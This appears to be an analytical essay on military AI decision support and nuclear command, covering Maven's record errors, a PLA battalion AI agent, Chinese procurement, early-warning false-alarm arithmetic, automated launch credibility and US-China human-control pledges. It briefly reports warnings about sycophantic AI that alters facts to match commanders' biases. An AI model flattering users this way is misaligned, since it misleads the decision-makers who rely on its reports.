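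Maven's weaknesses would be more likely than its strengths to carry over to a war with China, since outdated records and rushed reviews can occur against any enemy. Suppose an American database lists a Chinese base as a store for conventional missiles, but a nuclear unit moved in three years ago. An analyst noticed the change but recorded it in the wrong system, as happened with Minab. China's Rocket Force operates both kinds of missile, so the old entry looks plausible. American commanders strike the base to protect their ships, and Chinese leaders see an attack on their second-strike force. Their estimate of the probability of an American nuclear attack, which Ellsberg calls p, jumps even though nobody in Washington intended one.

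The length of the target list matters here. If one record in a hundred contains a mistake this serious, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is:

- on a list of 20 targets: 1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18 per cent
- on a list of 200 targets: 1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87 per cent

A lower average error rate would have saved lives in strikes on Iran even if some mistakes remained, but a single mistake in strikes on a nuclear power could outweigh the benefit of all the accurate ones.

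Before any shooting starts, the danger is probably smaller. Leaders would consider only a few targets, perhaps in person, and could spend half an hour or more on each. Software that assembles the evidence in minutes might give them longer to think. But their rival has seen the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in a day. It may fear that a conventional attack could destroy its command posts and missile bases before it could respond, even if an attack using Maven could not do this to a well-defended nuclear power. That fear could lead it to put its forces on alert earlier.

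## The Chinese military's AI command agents

The PLA is developing its own decision-support software, some of it for much smaller headquarters than those that use Maven. In March 2026 a team from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology described an AI agent for battalion commanders, who typically lead several hundred soldiers. An AI agent is software that works through a series of steps towards a goal without instructions at each one. La República's *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate más rápido* (2026) likens this agent to a digital "chief of staff". CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) names Bo Huang as the team's leader and reports that the journal *Command Control and Simulation* published the team's paper on 12 March.

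### How the agent looks for missing information

Every commander lacks some information about the enemy, but most of the gaps are harmless. The agent's main task is to find critical information requirements, the military term for unanswered questions on which an operation's success depends.

According to La República, the agent combines a language model with dynamic maps of the battlefield. The language model can read reports written in ordinary prose. The maps may also record relationships, as an earlier method from the same university did. *基于知识图谱的指挥员关键信息需求生成方法* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) proposed that method, which generates a commander's critical questions from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as "this company belongs to that battalion".

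A language model given ten reports about enemy tanks will summarise them but may not detect that none mentions artillery. A graph of how the enemy usually fights includes a place for artillery. If that place is still empty after the software has entered every report, the software can generate a question about the gap for the commander.

In one case in the team's simulation, the agent detected an enemy armoured battalion on the move, compared the movement with military doctrine and found that it lacked information about the enemy's reserves, which might be waiting in ambush. La República reports that the agent assigned reconnaissance units to find them. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani* reports only that it recommended sending them. If the agent can send units without approval, it is making decisions, not just supporting them.

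Relying on doctrine is risky because doctrine describes how an enemy is supposed to fight. If the enemy has already sent its reserves elsewhere, the commander may waste scarce drones searching for troops that aren't there. If the enemy uses a new tactic, the graph may have no empty place where it would show up.

### The simulated landing

The scenario was an amphibious landing of the kind China might attempt in a war over Taiwan. Digi24 reports that the team tested the agent against five military experts with an average of 12 years' service. Their experience was in amphibious warfare research, so headlines calling them commanders may be wrong.

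Other accounts include DonanımHaber's *Çin, Tayvan simülasyonunda yapay zeka komutanını sınadı* and The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation*. They all give the same two numbers but differ on what the numbers measure.

| Account | The 43 per cent figure | The figure above 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| The Defense Post | The AI decided faster than experienced commanders | Accuracy in identifying relevant information |
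| CW Pakistan | Headline: the AI was faster than human commanders. Text: the command team acted faster than before | Accuracy in recalling vital data under jamming |
| Digi24 | Both versions | Accuracy in recalling vital data under jamming |
| La República | The decision loop improved | Precision in recovering key data when communications failed |
| DonanımHaber | The decision loop became shorter | Accuracy of recall when communications failed |

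More plausibly, the agent sped up a team that was using it. The loop is Boyd's, which ends with action, and software that advises a commander can't complete that step alone. "Faster than before" also implies a comparison between the same kind of team with and without the agent. But press reports can't settle the question, and the number of reports adds little evidence, since Digi24 and The Defense Post both relied on the *South China Morning Post*.

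The size of the gain is also unclear. If a decision used to take 60 minutes, it would now take:

- with 43 per cent less time: 60 × (1 − 0.43) ≈ 34 minutes
- with 43 per cent more speed: 60 / 1.43 ≈ 42 minutes

La República's statement that response time fell by almost half fits the larger saving.

Five experts are too few to support a general claim about human commanders. If the agent and the experts were equally good, and each comparison were a coin toss, the agent would beat all five about 3 per cent of the time and at least four about 19 per cent of the time. Beating all five would therefore be fairly good evidence that the agent had an advantage in this scenario, but chance could easily explain four wins out of five. The press accounts do not give the experts' individual results.

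As with the patent classifiers, the recall figure is of little use without a precision figure. An agent that flagged every report would miss nothing vital, but a commander under fire would still have to read them all.

Good recall under jamming may also mean less than it seems to, because jamming blocks new reports but doesn't erase stored ones. Liu, Ma and Zhang (2026) built a battlefield planner around the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, with a memory module that fills in missing context in a user's question. An agent with such a memory could recall exactly where an enemy company was an hour ago, even if the company has since moved.

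La República reports that the agent outperformed human operators and conventional software. The figures in the press measure speed and recall, but not whether the agent's decisions were better, for example whether the landing force lost fewer soldiers or held more ground.

### New commanders and unfamiliar terrain

The developers acknowledge that the agent has a "cold start" problem. It uses a commander's past decisions as a reference, so it has little to refer to when the commander is new or has no recorded history. An army that landed on Taiwan would soon reach cities and mountains, but DonanımHaber reports that the team trained the agent for beach landings and had not thoroughly tested it in either environment.

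A longer record of decisions would ease the cold start, but if a commander has always attacked quickly, software that learns from this record may favour quick attacks and leave out reports that argue for waiting. *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026) reports that the PLA's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, called for action against a similar problem, the "severe threat" of AI models that alter facts to match their users' biases.

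CW Pakistan says that the PLA has "reportedly deployed" the agent and calls it part of frontline operations. More specifically, it says that the developers embedded the agent in a command information platform that can support a battalion. A laboratory can do this kind of software integration without any soldiers, and CW Pakistan names no unit that has trained with the agent.

There is also reason to distrust press coverage of this journal. Pekingnology earlier complained that the *South China Morning Post* had invented a "military AI" in its coverage of another paper from *Command Control and Simulation*. The newspaper itself had noted that the researchers gave no details of the supposed link between their system and Baidu's chatbot.

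In September 2026 the university was still looking for help with basic parts of such systems. *2026年度开放基金指南* (2026), a call for proposals from the university's national laboratory for big data and decision-making (大数据与决策国家级重点实验室), lists 12 topics. They include trustworthy decisions by several AI agents working together, a structured vocabulary for command decisions that covers both text and images, and labelling software that can't efficiently correct its accumulated errors. The call suggests that the field is young, but it doesn't prove that Huang's agent is unfinished, because universities often fund research on technology that is already in use.

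Other Chinese command models are also hard to judge from publications. *Design of large language model application of data middle platform* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes sample answers from a language model for command and control. Asked how a commander reaches a decision, the model lists the steps, starting with an analysis of the opponent. An officer cadet could list the same steps, but the hard part is carrying them out with bad information. The journal received the paper in November 2024 and published it in spring 2026, so the software may have been well over a year old when outsiders read about it.

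### What the PLA has asked companies to build

Procurement documents give a broader view of what the PLA wants than a single paper can. From these documents, Probasco and colleagues found that the PLA wanted decision-support systems mainly to forecast events around the world and to help commanders set objectives, allocate resources and coordinate forces.

The PLA asked for software that would collect news, social media posts and business data to predict social unrest, political tension and natural disasters. One request was for a display of "the development of major international and domestic events". Another appeared to be for a set of large models that could work together on video, images, speech, text and code. At least one request was for software to help operational commanders, who run whole campaigns, plan their response to major events.

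Other requests were more directly related to combat. One was for a shared "tactical cloud" with fast, reliable communications to connect reconnaissance with supporting fire. Another was for software that would let AI agents or people direct simulated forces and receive feedback as they did so. The researchers also found many requests for tools to detect American ships and submarines and to counter American satellites.

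These projects fit the PLA's theory of how to win. Its doctrine of "system destruction warfare" calls for paralysing an opponent by striking the communications, sensors and command systems that let its forces fight together. A related concept, "multi-domain precision warfare", relies on AI to help find an opponent's weak points. Striking these points is dangerous in a war between nuclear powers because they may include equipment that also serves nuclear forces.

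The dataset contains more than 9,000 requests, but only some concern command, because Probasco and colleagues define "AI-related" broadly enough to include virtual reality, data storage and factory robots. They did not count requests by task because many documents were too vague or covered several tasks. The requests are no longer online, and the study omits references to individual documents because they are sensitive, so its findings are hard to check.

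Public requests also give a skewed sample of Chinese military AI. The PLA published them to attract companies that had not worked with it before, partly because the state arms makers had struggled to develop the technology. The requests omit classified projects and anything the PLA develops in its own laboratories. Like the tenders Reuters reviewed, they do not prove that the PLA bought or used a system.

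Short deadlines could reflect either caution or haste. In three to six months a contractor can adapt an existing model and demonstrate it, but can't test it through a full year of exercises. The lack of testing is harmless if officers treat the result as an experiment and discard what fails, but dangerous if a prototype goes straight to the troops because it impressed a general. The requests don't show which is more common.

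Probasco and colleagues conclude that China's quick prototyping should further motivate American leaders to reform how the Pentagon buys technology and to experiment faster. They also want responsible adoption and talks with Beijing. Still, they treat evidence of small Chinese experiments as a reason for the United States to move faster, even though nobody has shown that the experiments produced a working command system.

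### AI as a substitute for combat experience

China last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. Some critics call the effect of long peace on the PLA "peace disease", and *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) studies the PLA's readiness for battle. FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots* (2025) argues that China has turned to AI as a substitute for direct combat experience, using detailed wargames, predictive models and algorithms that help to plan wars.

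CW Pakistan adds that PLA culture discourages people from taking responsibility for decisions. If so, an officer who fears blame may welcome a recommendation from software, and might accept even a bad one, because following it is easier to defend than overruling it.

AI models learn from examples, and the Chinese military, which has not fought a war for decades, has few of its own. It can use records of other countries' wars or generate data in simulations, but people who lack combat experience must then decide what a realistic battle looks like. The software may repeat their mistakes faster and make them seem more authoritative.

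AI can also help people gain experience. In *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战*, a report for *PLA Daily*, 张, 李 and 毛 (2026) describe a visit to a Rocket Force brigade whose soldiers had complained that earlier simulations felt like video games. In the brigade's new AI system, sensors on real troops and equipment feed data to a digital battlefield, where an automated opponent attacks them. During the visit, an unidentified aircraft approached at 1,000 metres, and the commander ordered the unit to its highest state of combat readiness. Jamming failed, and the aircraft came within a kilometre as a crew aimed at it.

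The brigade also uses AI to show which crew reacted slowly. Instructors used to score crews partly by impression. This feedback may well make soldiers better at shooting down drones. But they can't learn from it whether American forces would behave like the automated opponent, and practice that rewards speed may prepare them poorly for a real crisis in which an unidentified aircraft is an airliner. The article doesn't specify whether the brigade has nuclear or conventional missiles.

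Combat inexperience probably explains only part of China's interest in AI. The Pentagon has officers who have fought in Iraq, Afghanistan and Iran, and it still adopted Maven. Modern sensors produce more data than even an experienced staff can read.

### Human command and Party control

Chinese military writers generally insist that a person must make the final decision. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles published between January 2018 and June 2026. He counted 45 articles in 2018 that explicitly gave human commanders final authority over AI-enabled operations, and 153 in 2025. The newspaper usually argues that only a human can bear the risks and responsibility of war.

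Much of that increase came from growing coverage of AI. Compared with all the articles on AI, the number affirming human command was:

- in 2018: 45 / 967 ≈ 4.7 per hundred
- in 2025: 153 / 2,513 ≈ 6.1 per hundred

The reassurance became somewhat more common. Lim counted phrases and did not read each article closely. He also notes that the newspaper publishes nothing without official approval, so the articles show the PLA's stated position and not what its officers believe.

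Statements in 2026 emphasized automation more. InternetUA's *Китайські військові теоретики окреслили роль ШІ у війнах майбутнього* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, says that at a July study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for wider military use of AI and autonomous control. In the journal *China Military Science*, Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads a PLA engineering university, wrote that algorithms should design the best plans and AI should automate decisions in real time. Scholars from his university and the National University of Defense Technology proposed instead to strengthen decisions that people and machines make together.

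These positions could be compatible if the PLA automates small, urgent choices, such as how to stop an incoming drone, and leaves decisions to attack to people. But the boundary may be hard to keep, because even a small choice can start a fight. In Huang's simulation, sending scouts to find the reserves was small and sensible, but scouts near an enemy position can set off fighting.

The PLA has gone further in the laboratory. South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* describes software with supreme command over all branches of the PLA in computer wargames. Its developers, at a college of the PLA's National Defence University, modelled it on human commanders, including their flaws, and confined it to the laboratory. The experiment is consistent with the doctrine of human command because no real troops take orders from the software.

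Lim argues that Xi's purges of his generals reflect a distrust of human commanders, and that Xi hopes AI will compensate for them. On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Xi had appointed six members to the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, in 2022. Five are now gone, and the sixth, Zhang Shengmin, is a disciplinary official who has never commanded troops in the field.

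In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Nouwens likewise raises the possibility that AI-enabled command could bypass disloyal officers. It could let a few trusted leaders in Beijing see what distant units see and direct them more closely. A system like Huang's would also need a record of each commander's decisions, which superiors could use to identify those who depart from orders.

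The timing is a problem for Lim's argument. *PLA Daily* was already covering AI heavily in 2018, and the PLA issued its thousands of requests in 2023 and 2024, so the latest dismissals can't have started the programme. Xi has not given up on human officers either. *PLA Watch #19* (Morris, Gao and Cheng, 2026) reports that on 8 April he opened the first training programme for senior officers from across the PLA. Lim's argument explains why Xi may tolerate empty posts more convincingly than it explains why China wants military AI.

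AI doesn't remove the need for trust either, because people choose its data and write its rules. Asia Society's *PLA Watch #18* (2026) reports that the Chinese Academy of Engineering removed three members with defence backgrounds from its roster, including specialists in radar and missile guidance. A leader who distrusts engineers as well as generals has little reason to rely on the advice of either. Purges could also make systems like Huang's less useful. If dismissals at the top lead to promotions further down, more units will have new commanders, which is when the cold start problem is worst.

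### How public data could distort foreign signals

A battalion's landing plan has little direct connection to decisions about nuclear war. The PLA's requests for forecasting software bear more directly on strategic stability, because leaders could use such software to judge whether a rival is preparing to attack.

Suppose Washington sends an aircraft carrier towards Taiwan and states that the voyage is routine. Commentators publish 99 articles speculating about war. Forecasting software scores each text for hostility from 0 to 10, giving the official statement 2 and the articles an average of 7. Its overall reading depends on how its developers weighted the sources:

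- every text counts equally: (2 + 99 × 7) / 100 ≈ 7
- the official statement counts for half: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5

An engineer's choice, made long before the crisis, has changed the warning from severe to moderate. Either rating could be wrong, since governments sometimes call a voyage routine when it isn't. But a leader who sees only the score can't tell that it depends on how much one sentence is trusted.

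Public data also tend to omit signs of restraint. Threats and troop movements make news, but a private assurance or a quietly cancelled missile test may leave no public record. Software that learns only from public sources could therefore overestimate p, the chance that a rival will attack, even if those sources are accurate.

Some of the articles will be false. The PLA has asked companies for tools to generate and detect deepfakes, so its planners presumably know how easily others could put false information in the data. A third party could flood social media with fake videos of American troops boarding ships. If Beijing responded by trusting public information less, it would also trust genuine reassurances less.

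Such software could still give leaders better information than they get now. Subordinates who fear for their careers may hide news that contradicts the official view, but a program could show a leader hundreds of foreign articles that support the unwelcome conclusion. This works only if the developers haven't trained it to give pleasing answers, the danger *PLA Daily* described in June.

Nouwens warns that AI-enabled command in China would probably raise the risk of escalation, because foreign governments would not understand how the PLA reached its decisions or which data it used. An American official trying to calm a crisis could not know whether a speech had reached Xi as a full text, a line in a summary or a small change in a score.

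Probasco and colleagues recommend talks on minimum technical standards for decision-support systems, though they think binding commitments are unlikely. One useful standard would require the software to show official messages in full, separately from any score. Each government could adopt this standard without revealing how its system works. The other government could reduce the risk of a misreading by sending its most important messages directly to a person.

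## AI in nuclear command and early warning

Forecasting software may shape what leaders believe about a rival over weeks, but once a missile warning arrives, they have only minutes to respond. AI in nuclear command and control could sort data from the satellites and radars that watch for missiles, advise leaders on what a warning means, keep communications working so that orders get through during an attack, or launch weapons without a human order. Governments' public promises mostly concern the last of these uses, but a mistake in any of the others could also lead to war.

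### What is public about the United States, Russia and China

Nuclear powers watch for missile attacks using satellites that detect the heat of a missile's engines and radars that track it in flight. The United States and Russia have operated both since the Cold War. China is building up its own, and Vladimir Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping. AI could compare a hot spot with thousands of earlier launches, fires and reflections faster than an officer could. The three governments keep secret how their software turns such readings into an alarm, so outsiders can't tell how much of that software is AI.

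*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a computer program that the Soviet Union used more than forty years ago to estimate the risk of an American first strike and advise its leaders. Soviet officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their belief in American aggression. The resulting bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when Moscow raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during the NATO exercise Able Archer. The PLA's requests for software that forecasts world events have a similar purpose, though they don't show that nuclear commanders use such forecasts. Public accounts of the American system, Maven, describe conventional strikes. Language models would be risky advisers in a nuclear crisis if they behaved as they did in the games in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), where no model ever chose to withdraw.

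American plans are clearest for communications, because Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's programme to connect its forces, also covers nuclear command. If jamming cut a satellite link, software on a joint network might find another route for the president's order, perhaps through an aircraft or a cable. But the network could carry a false detection from a conventional tracking system to a nuclear commander's screen. An enemy who attacked the network to blind American ships might seem to be attacking nuclear command.

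Fujimoto and Benz note that in 2025 the Government Accountability Office recommended that the Pentagon develop a framework for measuring the programme's progress. Without one, even officials may struggle to tell how far the integration has gone. Russia and China publish much less about their nuclear communications.

The best-known step towards automatic launch is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union built during the Cold War so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Once someone had switched it on, the system monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker, so a launch still required a person. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that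 Perimeter was still in service.

Perimeter could make a crisis calmer, because leaders who trust it to retaliate after their deaths have less reason to launch on an unconfirmed warning, and a rival must expect heavy losses even if its strike destroys Moscow. In 2019 the American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin suggested that the United States might need its own AI-based system, because hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles leave less time to respond. However, communications can fail while the leaders are still alive. If a nuclear weapon exploded by accident during such a failure, the officer in the bunker would receive launch authority and have almost no way to check whether an attack had happened.

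### What one alarm is worth

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly showed American missiles on their way. Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the key officer on duty, judged the computer was wrong and did not report an attack to his superiors. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, the number the system had indicated.

Petrov was weighing the alarm against how likely such an attack was in the first place. Suppose that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000. A warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and on a day without an attack it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm. Over a million such days there would be:

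- real alarms: 100 attacks × 0.99 = 99
- false alarms: 999,900 quiet days × 0.001 ≈ 1,000
- chance that an alarm is real: 99 / (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9 per cent

The system catches nearly every attack, yet about ten of every eleven alarms are false, because quiet days are so much more common. Now suppose AI cuts false alarms tenfold without missing any more attacks:

- chance that an alarm is real: 99 / (99 + 100) ≈ 50 per cent

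With this improvement, the country would have a false alarm about once every 27 years instead of once every three, and its leaders would face fewer frightening decisions. But half the alarms would still be false. A government that launched its missiles at every alarm would start a nuclear war by mistake about once every 27 years.

A better warning system could even be more dangerous if leaders acted on its alarms without checking further. In Ellsberg's calculation, a government that would strike if the probability of a real attack exceeded 40 per cent would wait after an alarm that had a 9 per cent chance of being real, but strike after one that had a 50 per cent chance. Such a government needs a safe way to wait more than it needs a better alarm. If its submarines can still retaliate the next day, it can spend the half hour after an alarm finding out whether the attack is real.

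The result also depends heavily on the assumed daily chance of 1 in 10,000, which is pessimistic because it adds up to about 3.6 per cent a year. With the same two systems, the result would be very different in calmer or tenser times.

| Daily chance of attack | Alarm is real, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 | Alarm is real, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 per cent | 1 per cent |
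| 1 in 10,000 | 9 per cent | 50 per cent |
| 1 in 100 | 91 per cent | 99 per cent |

During a severe crisis, leaders would have good reason to believe an alarm they should have ignored a month earlier. But a crisis may also produce more false alarms, because both sides are moving forces, jamming radars and perhaps firing conventional missiles. If the false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 50 while the daily chance of attack was 1 in 100, an alarm would be real only about a third of the time. A leader who relied on the peacetime rate of 1 in 1,000 would put the chance of a real attack at 91 per cent.

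Adding a second sensor can help more than improving the first. In the original system, an alarm has a 9 per cent chance of signalling a real attack. If a radar with the same error rates, but whose errors are independent of the satellite's, also raises an alarm, the chance rises to about 99 per cent. If one AI model interprets the data from both sensors, and one in ten of the satellite's false alarms also produces a false radar alarm, the chance is only about 50 per cent. Shared software can therefore remove most of the value of a second sensor, even though the officer still sees two confirmations on the screen.

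### More time to think, but few attacks to learn from

Supporters of AI in early warning argue that it can process far more data than people can under time pressure. Schwartz and Horowitz explain that this could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. Fewer missed attacks would also help stability, because a rival would have less hope of a successful surprise attack. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who made an optimistic case for AI in 2021, add that it could search a country's own nuclear command system for weaknesses and find weapons sites in satellite images to help verify treaties. They still want a person to make every decision to use nuclear weapons.

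AI could give a president more time to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Suppose an incoming missile will land in 30 minutes. Staff need 12 minutes to confirm the warning and brief the president, and a launch order takes 8 minutes to reach the launchers, which leaves 10 minutes to decide. If software halves the staff's time, the president has 16 minutes. The gain disappears if the rival fields missiles that arrive 6 minutes sooner, or if commanders come to expect an answer 6 minutes sooner because the briefing is ready.

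The strongest objection to using AI in early warning is that AI learns from examples, and there are few examples of nuclear attack. Developers can train it on missile tests, space launches and simulations, but these may not resemble a real attack or the next unusual false alarm. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 apparently came from sunlight reflecting off clouds, and a simulation would have prepared the software for this only if its designers had thought to include it.

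Rare events also make warning software hard to test. To be 95 per cent confident that a system raises fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 days, engineers would need to see about 30,000 days without one:

- chance of no false alarm in 30,000 days at the limit: 0.9999^30,000 ≈ 5 per cent
- length of the trial: 30,000 / 365 ≈ 82 years

Running several copies would not shorten the trial of an early-warning model much if they all monitored the same sky and made the same mistakes. Testing the model on old sensor data would help if the developers had not already used that data to train it. A government in a hurry would probably rely on simulations, and after each software update it would be unclear whether the old results still applied.

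Enemies can also try to fool or sabotage the system. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which military officers, officials and academics could exploit a cyber weakness in an opponent's nuclear command, and many did. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this cyber capability launched a nuclear attack. Keeping the system off the internet is not enough to protect it, since the Stuxnet attack reached equipment at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant, which was not connected to the internet. A third party might fake an attack to start a war between two of its enemies.

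People might fail to catch an early-warning system's mistake. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a missile alert to be false, but automation bias might lead the next officer in his position to trust the machine. Connected systems can also act too fast for their supervisors to intervene. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but a nuclear strike on a city could not be undone.

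Objections to AI in nuclear command and early warning are weaker for some uses than others. Software that warns of a failing satellite sensor can make many mistakes without alarming a president. Merging every sensor's readings into one score is riskier because an error can mislead everyone at once. The most useful AI in a warning centre may be a program that looks for innocent explanations of an alarm, as long as officers can still see the original readings.

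### Are automated nuclear threats more credible?

Some leaders might want to automate nuclear launch decisions because the danger could make their threats more credible. Schelling compared nuclear confrontations to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window may win, because the other driver can see that they must swerve to avoid a crash. Handing the launch decision to a computer could have the same effect. A threat to start a nuclear war over a small country is hard to believe if a person must carry it out, but a computer could be programmed to launch regardless of retaliation.

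Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, Putin warned NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft but did not mention nuclear weapons. In the others, he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign of either. The order would come from Putin himself in some of these versions and automatically from an AI system in the rest. In the scenario, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that the order was real.

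The first experiment, in September 2023, included 800 members of the public. After the vague warning, 35 per cent thought that Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored it. After an explicit threat of either kind, 56 per cent did. People who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more likely to strongly oppose defying the threat (20 per cent, compared with 11 per cent).

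The second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out the statement that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Participants still found the automated threat more credible than the human one. It also seemed to make them slightly less willing to defy Russia, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The third, in October 2024, surveyed 117 members of the British parliament. On average they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 34.3 per cent after the vague warning, 38.5 per cent after the human threat and 39.1 per cent after the automated one. The difference between the two explicit threats was not statistically significant, so automation did not clearly make the threat more believable to politicians. But it did make them about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less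 sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought a retreat would be easier to explain to voters.

The results give governments only a weak reason to automate. A difference of nine percentage points among 117 MPs is about ten people, and they were answering questions about a hypothetical war. The MPs were also told as fact whether a computer controlled the missiles, which real leaders could not know for certain. A government can announce that a computer controls its missiles while secretly letting a general switch it off, and an opponent who suspects this has less reason to back down.

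Explicit threats also had drawbacks. In the first experiment, they made the public more afraid of Russia, more willing to increase military spending and less supportive of nuclear disarmament, although automation did not make these effects significantly worse. Members of the public thought an accidental launch was about 13 percentage points more likely with the automated system. The MPs' estimates did not differ significantly, perhaps because they assumed that a government would test such a system thoroughly. Fear of accidents may even be useful to a leader who wants to frighten an opponent. Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend automation and see international limits on it as one possible remedy.

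### Promises of human control

China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have made policy commitments to limit AI and automation in nuclear command. The best known came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz do not include Russia, which inherited the Soviet Perimeter system, in their list of states with such commitments.

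In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two broader bills intended to preserve human judgement, accountability and skills as the American armed forces adopt AI. In *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, Frudd (2026) reported in November that neither had passed. Frudd also reported that on 30 September the Pentagon announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

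The United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI in September 2026, after Xi visited Washington. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official descriptions, which are almost identical except for the name. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue. Both governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

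In a speech on 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

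Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent announced they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The agreement is broader than the 2024 promise because it covers conventional operations, but the evidence for it is weaker. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

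China's account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported Xi's call for the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", in a sentence that does not mention military operations. Trump said that he and Xi both favoured at least minimal safeguards. When reporters asked what those would be, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

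Putin joined them the same day for a three-way summit. The leaders' joint declaration reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. China still rejects three-way talks on arms reductions because its own arsenal is much smaller. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists the other subjects as reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and limits on international courts. None concerns AI, although Putin told reporters that all three leaders broadly agreed that they need to watch some of its security risks.

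By late November, the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue and set up an incident channel. Separately, their leaders had reached an oral understanding in Shenzhen that only the American side had described in detail. The understanding could still give officers some protection against pressure to automate, if both leaders have told their generals that a person must approve a major attack.

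### What counts as human control

Perimeter would pass a simple test of human control, because an officer in a bunker must still launch the missiles. So would a system in which AI detects an attack, estimates its size, recommends a response and gives a president thirty seconds to agree. The 2024 promise covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but does not address how software may influence what the decision-maker believes.

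It also doesn't specify who that person is. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to military commanders in some circumstances, so the "human" could be an elected leader with a full staff or an officer under stress with only one screen to rely on. Bessent's word "involved" is even looser, since it could cover someone whose only role is to have a minute to cancel a launch started by a computer.

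"Major" is undefined too. Raising the alert level of missile units may not count as a major military operation, yet it can frighten a rival into doing the same. Sending drones to follow a submarine may not count either, even if the submarine carries nuclear missiles. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations.

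A more exact promise might require a leader's positive order for every launch, at least two kinds of sensor that share no software, and access to the original readings. Governments could agree to such terms without revealing their codes or war plans, but they would find it much harder to prove that they were complying.

### Why software is hard to inspect

Arms-control inspectors have usually had something physical to measure. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned only the SS-20. The neutron emissions from their warheads differed, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart with a neutron detector, without dismantling them.

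No comparable instrument can show that a nuclear command system requires a human order. A single setting may control whether the software waits for approval, and an operator could change it minutes after inspectors left. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of the program and check later that nobody had altered it, but they would need access to some of the world's most secret computers. The fingerprint also wouldn't show how the program would behave in an attack. Researchers are developing methods to work out what the numbers inside AI models do, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

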